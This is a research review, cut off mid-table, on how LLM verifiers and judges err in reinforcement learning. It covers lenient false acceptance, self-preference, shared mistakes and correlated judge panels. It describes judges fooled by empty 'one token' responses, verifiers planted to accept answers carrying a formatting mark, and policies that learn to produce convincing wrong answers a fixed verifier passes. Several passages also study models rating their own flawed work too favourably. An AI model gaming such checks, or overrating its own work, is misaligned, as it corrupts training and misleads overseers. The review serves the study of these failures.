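Zhou and colleagues tested how much verification depends on which model wrote the answer. They used each of 15 models, ranging from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters to GPT-4o, both as a solver, which answers questions, and as a verifier. The 4,444 questions came from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and each solver answered every question 64 times. For each question, the verifiers judged eight of each solver's answers, four right and four wrong where the solver had produced enough of both. The verifiers had no reference answer and wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

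Strong solvers mostly fail on hard questions, so if verifiers miss more of their errors, the difficulty of the questions might be the reason. To rule this out, Zhou and colleagues compared false acceptance only on questions that every solver answered incorrectly at least once, using one wrong answer from each solver per question.

Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger solver. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern in all three subject areas. The pattern also held with two other prompts, a verifier of 235 billion parameters, and two verifiers that reason at length. Acceptance of right answers changed much less, staying mostly above 70% and approaching 100% for the strongest solvers.

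A verifier's false acceptance rate can rise from 32% to 83% without any change in its threshold for accepting, if the wrong answers become more convincing. In signal detection terms, the average wrong answer is 0.47 standard deviations below the threshold at the first rate and 0.95 above it at the second. If Qwen2.5-72B accepted 90% of right answers from the weak solver and 97% from the strong one, its d′, which measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, would fall from 1.75 to 0.93. Its c, which measures the threshold relative to the midpoint between the average right and wrong answers, would fall from −0.41 to −1.42.

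In one problem, for example, two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. Llama-3.1-8B correctly found that the sum is odd if exactly one person picks 2, but then counted that case as even and got a probability of 1. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, worked out the correct answer, 13/18, and rejected the solution. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2 and got 25/36, but its later steps followed correctly from that mistake. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this solution, even though it had solved the problem correctly when checking Llama-3.1-8B's.

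Zhou and colleagues checked whether this explanation holds more widely by having GPT-4.1-mini examine 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, mistakes in basic mathematics and missing final answers. These surface errors became less common as the solver's ability rose. This fits the explanation, but GPT-4.1-mini is also a language model and may overlook mistakes in coherent writing. If so, it would report fewer surface errors in strong solvers' answers even if they were equally common. A more direct test would take wrong answers from a single solver and compare the verdicts on those with and without surface errors.

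Faulty reference answers could also exaggerate the effect, but they can't explain most of it. When the reference is wrong, a strong solver is more likely to give the correct answer, which the test counts as wrong. Suppose Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of truly wrong answers from both solvers and 5% of right ones. For the rejection rate on Qwen3-32B's supposedly wrong answers to fall to 17%, about four in five of those answers would have to be right.

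The effect makes verifiers less useful for strong solvers. On fairly easy math questions, Gemma2-27B was right 10.3 percentage points more often than Gemma2-9B. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points, because GPT-4o caught more of Gemma2-9B's mistakes.

### Hard questions cause false rejections

Harder questions have the opposite effect, leading verifiers to reject more right answers. Gupta and Joshi quote figures from this study showing that GPT-4o rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of questions and 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter. Difficulty had no clear effect on false acceptance for most verifiers.

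The reason seems to be that verifiers tend to solve the question themselves and compare answers. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls of different colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball from his bag into hers. A small solver correctly answered that the two bags have a 1/3 chance of ending up with the same contents, since two of the six balls in Bob's bag have the colour that Alice moved. GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected the correct answer.

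Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini again to look for such mistakes in GPT-4o's verdicts on 5,000 correct answers at each level of difficulty. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections contained one. Failed attempts to solve the question are therefore a major cause of false rejection, but most cases have some other cause or a mistake GPT-4.1-mini missed.

Comparing answers in this way can make a verifier worse than chance. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It rejects every right answer, because none matches its own, and accepts the half of wrong answers that do match. Its J is −0.5. Zhou and colleagues explain the below-chance results on their hardest logical reasoning questions this way, since some of those questions had only three options.

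### Larger verifiers are more accurate but not reliably stricter

Zhou and colleagues compared each model's accuracy in answering questions with its balanced accuracy as a verifier. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, which equals (J + 1)/2. On questions of medium difficulty, which the models answered correctly 40% to 50% of the time, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's own ability to answer questions. On hard mathematics questions, with success rates of 10% to 30%, it levelled off at about 0.65, a J of only 0.30. On hard questions in the other two areas, it hardly rose.

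As with the prime numbers, a verifier that can solve a question may still miss mistakes in other answers to it, even when the question is easy. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both answer nearly all of the easiest mathematics questions, but their balanced accuracies when verifying answers to those questions differed by about 0.1.

Like J, balanced accuracy doesn't show whether the errors are mostly false acceptances or false rejections. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured the two rates separately in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using verifiers with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, again without reference answers. Larger verifiers rejected fewer right answers, but their false acceptance rates changed inconsistently and often rose.

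A verifier can therefore become both more accurate and more lenient as it grows. Suppose a small verifier rejects 30% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones, while a larger one rejects only 10% of right answers and still accepts 30% of wrong ones. J rises from 0.4 to 0.6, which indicates better accuracy, and the criterion falls from 0 to −0.38, which indicates leniency.

Whether false acceptance rises with a verifier's ability depends on whose answers the verifier judges. Lu and colleagues found that it rose when models judged their own answers. But a more capable verifier is also a stronger solver, so more convincing answers could explain the whole increase. False acceptance also rose when models judged other members of their own family. That increase is harder to explain this way because, with self-judgments excluded, the largest model in a family judges answers from weaker solvers,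 on average, than the smallest model does.

When verifiers judged answers from other families, false acceptance fell slightly as the verifier's own problem-solving improved. This is the cleanest comparison, because every member of a family then judges the same set of solvers. The decrease suggests that the increase within families comes from the resemblance between verifier and solver rather than from size.

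### Empty answers and the largest judges

Larger judges can also be easier to fool with responses that have no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such responses, including a colon, a blank space and the word "Solution". The judges had the question and the reference answer.

In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of these responses that the judges accepted did not rise or fall steadily with size. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest, but its verdicts on ordinary answers agreed with people's only slightly more often than chance would predict. Acceptance rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. On average, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6% of the empty responses and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8%. Yet the larger model was more accurate on the ordinary answers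 in VerifyBench's standard sample, at 94.3% against 89.1%, so accuracy on such answers is a poor guide to how easily a judge can be fooled.

Size mattered much less in the Llama 3 family, where the 8-billion-parameter model accepted 76.9% of the empty responses and the 70-billion-parameter model accepted 80.6%. GPT-4o accepted 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%, so capable models are not always lenient.

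Zhao and colleagues suggest a possible explanation for the Qwen pattern. The smallest model might reject any answer that looks different from the reference, while slightly larger ones might accept answers that only loosely resemble it. Medium-sized models might compare the two answers properly. The largest might solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution, ignoring the response. Zhao and colleagues occasionally saw Claude 4 do this, but seldom saw it in other models.

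As a partial test, they removed the question from the prompt so that the models had nothing to solve. The table shows the average share of empty responses that two Qwen2.5 models accepted with the standard prompt, with the question removed, and with step-by-step reasoning followed by a majority vote over five verdicts.

| Dataset | 7B, standard | 7B, no question | 7B, reasoning and vote | 72B, standard | 72B, no question | 72B, reasoning and vote |
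|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR (general knowledge) | 9.0% | 0.2% | 34.6% | 51.4% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| NaturalReasoning (open-ended questions) | 15.2% | 2.3% | 23.9% | 62.3% | 50.1% | 34.5% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 12.8% | 0.7% | 87.6% | 87.6% | 0.0% | 95.5% |
| MATH (high-school mathematics) | 22.1% | 6.1% | 51.6% | 78.7% | 2.8% | 81.0% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.9% | 0.0% | 4.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 38.1% |

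Removing the question nearly eliminated false acceptance by the 72-billion-parameter model in mathematics, as the conjecture predicts. But the model still accepted half of the empty responses on NaturalReasoning, even though it had no question to solve. The standard prompt also required a bare YES or NO, which left no room to write out a solution. Qwen2.5-72B is unlikely to have solved AIME problems without any working, yet it accepted 54.0% of the empty responses to them. It may have judged whether the reference answer was plausible instead of comparing the response with it.

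Studies from 2026 give further reasons not to predict a verifier's errors from its size. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026), which examines agents that check and repair their plans, reports that Mistral-7B had a false acceptance rate of about 71%, while Llama-3-8B, a model of nearly the same size, had a false rejection rate of at least 53%. A comparison between a small model from one family and a large model from another may therefore reflect the difference between families.

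*PerMIT* (2026), a paper on protecting the stored memory of AI agents, found that even false rejection does not always fall with verifier size. A verifier with 4 billion parameters blocked harmless content less often than one with 2 billion for only five of the seven agent models tested. The choice of agent model affected the results more than the choice of verifier, as the choice of solver did in the study by Zhou and colleagues. But security checks differ from answer verification, and a gap of 2 billion parameters is small.

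### Longer reasoning has no consistent direction

Reasoning before the verdict raised Qwen2.5-7B's average acceptance rate for empty responses from 12.6% to 40.4%, but lowered Qwen2.5-72B's from 66.8% to 50.9%. Llama-3-8B's rate fell on all five datasets, including from 82.0% to about 8% on AIME.

These results don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because Zhao and colleagues introduced reasoning and the majority vote at the same time. A majority vote amplifies a judge's existing tendency to accept or reject an answer. With five independent verdicts, a 70% chance of acceptance on each becomes 84% for the majority, and a 30% chance becomes 16%. Some of the increases and decreases may come from the vote, though Li and colleagues' comparison of short and long verdicts gave mixed results without one.

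Zhou and colleagues found that two versions of Qwen3 trained to reason at length caught more errors on easy questions than on hard ones, while the other verifiers' error detection had no clear relationship with difficulty. Extra reasoning seems to help most when the verifier can solve the question. However, both Qwen3 versions missed more errors as the solver became stronger.

Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after they were trained to reason. The trained models accepted more of their own wrong answers but were better at judging answers from other model families. Training also made the models better at solving problems, so their own wrong answers may have become more convincing. The improvement on other families' answers is evidence against the idea that reasoning itself makes a verifier lenient.

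### A fixed verifier and an improving policy

In training, the policy is the solver. If it improves while the verifier stays the same, the verifier's false acceptance rate may rise because the policy's remaining mistakes are more convincing. Training also selects for such mistakes, because when a group contains both accepted and rejected answers, GRPO reinforces the wrong answers the verifier accepts and discourages those it rejects.

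Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of careless wrong answers and 80% of coherent ones. If four fifths of the policy's wrong answers are careless at first, the false acceptance rate is 24%. If training reverses the proportions, the rate rises to 66%, even though the verifier still accepts the same share of each type.

The number of false acceptances may still fall, because a better policy makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the policy's accuracy rises from 30% to 80% and the verifier rejects 10% of correct answers throughout. Among 1,000 answers, false acceptances fall from 168 to 132, and precision rises from 62% to 85%. But J falls from 0.66 to 0.24, so each verdict carries less information about whether an answer is correct. A developer who monitored only precision would think the verifier was improving.

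False rejection may also rise, because a better policy gives more right answers to hard questions. For example, a verifier might reject 0.6% of right answers to easy questions and 49.0% of right answers to hard ones, as GPT-4o did on the easiest and hardest quarters. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, if the policy is right on 90% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones, the verifier rejects 3% of its right answers. If the policy improves to 100% and 60%, the verifier rejects 19%. A static test on the early policy's answers would miss this increase too.

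Researchers still mostly don't know whether verifiers become more lenient in this way during real training. Gupta and Joshi note that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of answers, and that researchers have not directly measured how this drift affects exploitable errors in reinforcement learning. The closest evidence they cite is that a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, became less accurate as the policy trained. This doesn't show whether false acceptances, false rejections or both increased.

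Code makes the measurement easier, because running a program's tests shows whether it passes. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on simple Python problems with verifiers that predicted test results without running the tests. The policy's average test score started at 0.487 and peaked at 0.704 with a verifier of 4 billion parameters, 0.871 with one of 30 billion, and 0.900 when the actual tests supplied the reward. The larger verifier was more useful here, though the researchers trained only one policy with each.

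They also tracked each verifier's accuracy, precision and recall (the share of right answers accepted) throughout training. Together, these measures determine both error rates, which most studies don't report. But each verifier judged only the answers of the policy it was training, so differences between their error rates could come from the verifiers or from the answers.

Experiments with planted errors allow more control. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), researchers made a verifier accept wrong answers that contained a particular formatting mark and followed the errors through training. The false acceptance rate of such a verifier depends on how often the policy's wrong answers contain the mark, so it can rise without any change to the verifier or any improvement in the policy.

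A fixed test can also fail to predict which verifier will train the best policy. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical, legal and financial tasks. On the hard medical tasks, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B each had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.76 when compared with frontier models' verdicts on a fixed set of responses. Training with Gemma 4 26B as the verifier produced one of the best policies, but training with Qwen3 8B, which was judging a policy that had started as a copy of itself, produced one worse than the untrained model. The researchers did not establish why, and a change in error rates during training is only one possible explanation.

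The effect might be smaller in training than Zhou and colleagues' results suggest, for two reasons. First, they compared 15 separate models, which differ in style as well as ability, whereas a policy in training may change more gradually. Second, their verifiers had no reference answers. A verifier with a reference can reject a coherent derivation because its final answer doesn't match, so the risk is probably greatest for proofs, open-ended writing and other tasks without a single answer to compare against.

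Researchers could measure the drift by saving copies of a policy at several points in training, asking each copy the same questions, and having the same verifier judge the answers. People or a more reliable check would have to decide which answers were right. Repeating the test with and without giving the verifier a reference answer would also show how much protection the reference gives.

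## Sycophancy, self-preference and shared mistakes

Suppose a policy answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and a verifier with no reference answer accepts this. There are at least four possible reasons. The verifier may defer to whoever offered the answer, which is sycophancy. It may tend to accept answers regardless of their content or author. It may favour its own output, if the same model wrote the answer. Or it may share the policy's mistake and would have answered Sydney too.

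All four causes lead to the same false acceptance, so an error rate can't distinguish them. But false acceptance should change differently depending on the cause when the verifier isn't told who wrote the answer, when it is asked "Is this wrong?" instead of "Is this right?", and when the answer comes from another model family.

| Explanation | Author hidden | Question reversed | Answer from another family |
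|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Falls | Falls, if the wording suggests that the user doubts the answer | No change |
| Habit of saying yes | No change | Falls, because "yes" now means rejection | No change |
| Self-preference | No change if the model recognises its own style, falls if it relies on being told | No change | Falls |
| Shared mistakes | No change | No change | Falls, if the families make different mistakes |

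Self-preference and shared mistakes are the hardest pair to separate because their predictions are almost the same. Reversing the question removes a preference for the word "yes" but doesn't correct a low threshold for accepting answers. When Xu and colleagues asked two Qwen3 models to look for errors, the models still accepted about nine in ten wrong solutions, which a preference for "yes" is unlikely to explain.

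### Whether verifiers defer to a user

Sycophancy can lead a verifier to accept wrong answers. Developers train chatbots on human preferences, and people prefer responses that agree with them. Verifiers are often chatbots trained this way, and one that treats submitted answers as a user's claims will agree with them too often.

Good evidence supports the claim that training encourages sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) cites earlier findings that both people and preference models rate responses higher when they affirm the user, so training on those ratings rewards agreement even when the user is wrong.

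It is less clear whether a verifier treats the answer it checks as a user's claim. Shapira and colleagues took multiple-choice questions that four frontier models answered correctly, added a statement backing a wrong option, and varied who made it. The models followed the statement more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a lookup tool. In another test, the researchers told the models in the prompt either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief shifted answers by a similar amount in both cases, so a tendency to seek the user's approval did not seem to cause the shift.

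Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is part of a general tendency to update on information in the prompt and to give unsupported claims too much weight. This partly supports the argument, because a verifier could defer to an answer even without a user to please. But it also suggests that an answer without a credible source would have limited influence. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), which told models how friends, experts or other language models had answered a question, reports that human experts influenced them more than other models did, and in RLVR the answer comes from another model.

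Sycophancy is an even weaker explanation for leniency when the verifier has a reference answer. In a study by Shapira and colleagues, models sided more often with a more trustworthy source than with the user when the two backed different wrong options. A verifier's prompt presents the reference as correct, so a deferential verifier should favour the reference and reject answers that differ from it. Yet Li and colleagues found that general-purpose models with a reference were lenient in nine of twelve combinations.

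Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They asked models to rate the correctness of code patches for real software bugs, placing the same patch either in the user's turn of a new conversation or in the model's own earlier turn. Deference to the user should raise ratings in the user's turn, but the models gave higher ratings to patches in their own turn. The models could still defer to users somewhat, with a stronger bias toward their own turn outweighing that deference. Explicit labels such as "you wrote this" had little effect.

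The usual tests of sycophancy also differ from verification. Shapira and colleagues chose questions that the models could answer correctly, so following the user meant abandoning a right answer. Verifiers often judge answers to questions they can't solve, so they have no right answer to abandon.

Telling a verifier not to defer might not make it more accurate. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time, and 27% of the time when the position came from a credible source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. In half of these cases, the suggestion was correct and the model's initial answer was wrong. Prompts that discouraged sycophancy also made models less responsive to reliable sources. If the same happens in verification, such a prompt would make the verifier stricter without making it better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

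### Agreeableness as a description

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) call it "agreeableness bias" when a judge accepts nearly all valid outputs but catches few invalid ones. The term describes this pattern without identifying its cause.

Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, and all fourteen models judged it. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge could miss most of the invalid feedback and still have high overall accuracy.

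The typical judge accepts 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback, which gives a d′ of 1.08 and a c of −1.21. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rejection rate for invalid feedback (53.5%) but the lowest acceptance rate for valid feedback (83.8%), for a d′ of 1.07 and a c of −0.45. It was therefore no better than the typical judge at telling valid feedback from invalid, and rejected more invalid feedback because its threshold was stricter.

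Self-preference can't explain most of this leniency, because eight of the fourteen judges had written none of the labelled feedback and the other six had each written only a fraction of it. Sycophancy, shared mistakes and a general tendency to answer yes all remain possible explanations. Repeating the test with the question "Is this feedback invalid?" and with different stated authors would help separate these explanations.

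In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty responses, such as a colon. This is the clearest evidence of a general tendency to accept answers, because a colon makes no claim the model could defer to, contains no mistake it could share and has no style it could recognise. However, the model may have been judging the reference answer instead of the response.

*Verification Mirage* provides weaker evidence of the same kind. After a verifier had accepted answers about medical images, the study replaced each image with the most similar one available. The verifier still accepted 74% of the wrong answers and 80% of the right ones. Acceptance therefore depended only loosely on the image, though some replacements may have shown the same medical finding.

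### Preference for one's own output

Early studies of self-preference asked a model to compare its own text with text from another source. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that models that were better at recognising their own text also preferred it more strongly. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found the preference even when the prompt didn't name the author, and proposed familiarity as the cause. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity, meaning that each successive word is easy for the model to predict.

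But a model may favour its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this on mathematics, factual questions and code, where they could check which answers were right. In pairs with one right answer and one wrong one, Qwen2.5-72B was correct about 97% of the time when it chose its own mathematics answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Strong models were therefore usually right to prefer their own answers, but they were bad at recognising when those answers were wrong.

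Even the 86% doesn't establish self-preference, because a model that got a question wrong is likely to be a poor judge of any answer to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measuring how much the judge's vote changed. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained.

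On MATH-500, most models had no significant preference for their own wrong answers after the correction. Qwen2.5-72B kept a preference of 20 percentage points, down from an original rate of 54%, but this result comes from only 20 questions. The 54% rate is lower than the 86% partly because Roytburg and colleagues measured the probability of each vote instead of the final verdict. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, seven of the eleven models kept a significant preference.

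These comparisons have limited relevance to leniency, because a judge that has to choose the better of two answers can't accept both. Khullar and colleagues' code ratings are more relevant. When models rated their own patches in a new conversation, they separated passing patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.99. The area fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. Ratings rose most for failing patches.

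Shared mistakes can't easily explain this fall, because the models could identify their failing patches in a new conversation. Something about the original conversation made them more lenient toward their own work. The effect was much weaker when another model had written the patch, even if the patch appeared in the same place. A verifier in RLVR usually receives each answer in a new prompt, which should avoid most of this bias, but an agent that reviews its work in the same conversation can still be affected.

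### When the verifier would make the same mistake

A verifier that doesn't know the answer can be harsh rather than lenient. Suppose it solves open-ended questions itself and accepts only answers that match its own. If it is right 60% of the time, independently of the policy, and its wrong answers vary widely, it will reject 40% of right answers and accept hardly any wrong ones. It would accept many wrong answers only if it made the same mistakes as the policy.

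*Verification Mirage* measured how often models repeat their own mistakes. For each of 1,503 wrong answers, the model that wrote it solved the question again without seeing that answer. The model repeated its error, or gave an answer compatible with it, 76% of the time and found the right answer only 8% of the time. Sycophancy can't explain the repeated errors, because the prompt contained no answer to defer to.

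The researchers also used this procedure as a verification method, comparing the new answer with the original. The average false acceptance rate was 83% to 95% on the five datasets, compared with 68% to 76% for ordinary verification. If deference to the submitted answer were the main problem, hiding it should have reduced false acceptance. Lenient comparison of the two answers may explain some of the increase, but this is still strong evidence against sycophancy as the main cause in this setting.

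The study's main experiment tested whether verifiers accept their own errors more often than other models' errors. Six vision-language models, which take images and text as input, answered questions from five medical datasets. The researchers kept only the wrong answers, 20,394 in total, and had all six models judge every one. Each judgment used a new conversation and the same prompt, which did not name the model that wrote the answer. This produced 122,364 judgments in which every acceptance was an error.

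A verifier might often accept its own errors because it accepts most answers, or because its errors are unusually hard for any verifier to detect. The statistical model therefore included a term for each verifier's overall tendency to accept and another for how readily verifiers accepted each generator's errors. With both accounted for, it estimated how much the odds of acceptance rose when the verifier and the generator were the same model.

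| Verifier | Odds ratio for its own errors |
|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 |

All six effects were statistically significant. If a verifier would accept a wrong answer 50% of the time when another model wrote it, an odds ratio of 2.32 raises the chance of acceptance to 70%, and one of 8.53 raises it to 90%.

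The researchers caution that this doesn't identify the cause, which might be shared blind spots, the style of the answers or some other property of the model. They then tested whether verifiers simply favour their own output, using 1,200 answers, half of them right. On average, verifiers accepted their own answers more often than other models' answers, by about 10 percentage points when the answers were right and about 18 when they were wrong. The gap between these two differences was 7.1 points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0), and the researchers conclude that general self-preference can't explain the whole effect. However, the gap varied widely between verifiers and was negative for two of the six.

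The extra acceptance of right answers doesn't establish self-preference either. A verifier that solves the question again will tend to repeat its earlier reasoning and reach the same answer, so it would accept more of its own answers whether they are right or wrong.

### Similar models in different families

If shared mistakes cause false acceptance, it should be more common when the solver and verifier are more similar, even if they are different models. Lu and colleagues tested this with twelve models from four families. They used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content, to measure the similarity between two models' solutions to the same questions. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own, both within families and across 108 pairings of models from different families.

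A uniform tendency to accept answers doesn't easily explain this result, because it would make the verifier equally lenient toward every solver. Sycophancy wouldn't predict it either, since nothing in the prompt made one solver more credible than another. But an embedding reflects wording as well as reasoning, so the experiment can't separate a preference for familiar text from shared mistakes. Strong models may also resemble one another, and their coherent errors are harder to detect.

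Self-checking by the solver also favours shared mistakes. Lu and colleagues found that Qwen3 models checked their work without being asked in 96% of their solutions and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A second check by the same model added almost nothing for Qwen3 and DeepSeek. If a model has already corrected the errors it can detect, the wrong answers that remain will mostly contain errors it can't detect.

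The evidence therefore favors shared mistakes over sycophancy as an explanation when a verifier has no reference and judges its own answers. The case is weaker for answers from other models. In these experiments, shared mistakes and familiar style usually occur together, and the judgments of student feedback could also reflect sycophancy. In proof checking, the cause is also unclear. The judges in *QEDBENCH* that gave high marks to invented proofs of false statements may have deferred to the question, which presented the statement as true, or they may have missed the invented steps.

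A better test would start by asking the verifier each question without showing it an answer. Researchers could then compare how often it accepts wrong answers to questions it got right with how often it accepts wrong answers that repeat its own mistake. Rewriting each answer in another model's style would test for familiarity, and changing its stated author would test for sycophancy. If false acceptance stayed high only for the repeated mistakes, shared mistakes would be the best explanation.

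### Why panels of judges remove little of the lean

Using several judges works well only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

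Kohli calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of these. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%.

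The effect on the panel's leniency depends on how lenient each judge is. The table shows how often a majority of nine judges would accept a wrong answer, first with independent errors and then with the correlation Kohli measured. The last column assumes a beta-binomial model, in which some wrong answers convince most judges and others convince few.

| Wrong answers accepted by each judge | Nine independent judges | Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 |
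|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 26% |
| 70% | 90% | 74% |

With correlated errors, the panel reduces a false acceptance rate of 30% only to 26%. If each judge accepts 70% of wrong answers, voting raises the rate further, as it does with repeated verdicts from one judge, but correlation limits the increase. The correlation was measured on judgments of sentence pairs, so the figures for answer verification may differ. Kohli found a similar result, 1.99 effective votes, when the judges chose the better of two responses.

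Repeated votes from one model are even less useful. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 between votes within juries made up of a single Qwen3 model. By Kohli's formula, nine such votes are equivalent to at most 1.05 independent votes.

Choosing judges from different families helped little. Errors correlated at about 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. A panel with the best judge from each of the seven families was worth only 1.93 independent votes. Lu and colleagues found that verification works better across families, but the two results are compatible because Lu and colleagues compared a verifier with the solver it was judging, while Kohli compared judges with one another. A verifier from a different family than the solver may catch more of the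 solver's mistakes, but a second verifier from a third family may catch mostly the same ones as the first.

In the study of student feedback, a majority vote of the fourteen judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues then let any four judges veto an item, which caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback while still accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. The panel still accepted more than two thirds of the invalid feedback because fewer than four judges had objected to it.

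Panels can reduce bias more when their members err in opposite directions. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that combining two judges was enough to reduce bias in ratings of sentiment and toxicity, and that using more than three helped little further. When one judge rates too high and another too low, averaging cancels part of the error, but a panel of only lenient verifiers has no harsh members to offset the error.

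## Random errors and the speed of learning

A verifier's errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the answer is right. For example, a verifier might reject every right answer with a probability of 10%, whatever the question, wording or format. Real verifiers rarely behave this way, since most of their mistakes depend on something specific in the question or answer. But random errors are the easiest kind to analyse, and researchers can produce them at a known rate by flipping some of a correct verifier's verdicts. In theory, if J is positive, random errors only slow training. Experiments mostly support this, but the delay can become a lasting loss of accuracy when training stops early or when the algorithm keeps the policy near its starting point.

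### How random errors shrink the learning signal

Let an answer's correctness be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. With random errors, the average reward for an answer is

expected reward = false acceptance rate + J × correctness

The average reward is the false acceptance rate for a wrong answer and 1 minus the false rejection rate for a right answer. The difference between them is J. For example, if a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, the average rewards are 0.2 and 0.9, so J = 0.7.

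GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward. The false acceptance rate adds the same amount to every answer's expected reward, so subtracting the mean removes it. Suppose two of eight answers are right. A correct verifier gives a mean of 0.25, so right answers are 0.75 above the mean and wrong answers are 0.25 below it. With the verifier above, the expected mean is 0.375, so right answers are on average 0.525 above it and wrong answers 0.175 below it. Both distances are multiplied by J, which is 0.7 here.

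GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Gupta and Joshi point out that this division adds a second factor, so J is the exact factor only for methods that subtract the mean without dividing. The second factor determines which of the two errors slows learning more.

### Three directions of learning

Rad and colleagues derived an equation for how the policy's answers to one question change during training. Here p is the share of its answers that are wrong. In the simplest version, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer,

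rate of change of p = −η × [J / σ(p)] × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the verifier's rewards. If the verifier accepts a share q of all answers, σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)), and q = 1 − false rejection rate − J × p.

The ratio J/σ(p) is the average difference in advantage between a right answer and a wrong one. The product p(1 − p) appears twice because GRPO works by comparing right answers with wrong ones, and because a given change to the policy's parameters shifts its probabilities most when right and wrong answers are equally likely. Learning never starts if the policy has no chance of producing a right answer.

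Everything in the equation except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction:

- If J is above zero, the share of wrong answers falls toward zero.
- If J is zero, the share drifts without any systematic direction.
- If J is below zero, wrong answers become more common until they take over.

A verifier with J = 0.3 should therefore bring the policy to the same final accuracy as a perfect verifier, but in more steps. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate" and estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps. Their estimate is correct when half of the answers are wrong and the two error rates are equal, but σ(p) changes the figure in other cases. For example, if the policy is right only 12.8% of the time and both error rates are 25%, learning is initially about 2.8 times slower.

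### An experiment with flipped test results

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Python programming, where unit tests provided the correct verdicts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 problems, with eight answers per problem, and flipped verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. The accuracy below is the average on 594 other problems, of which the untrained model solved 12.8%.

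| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
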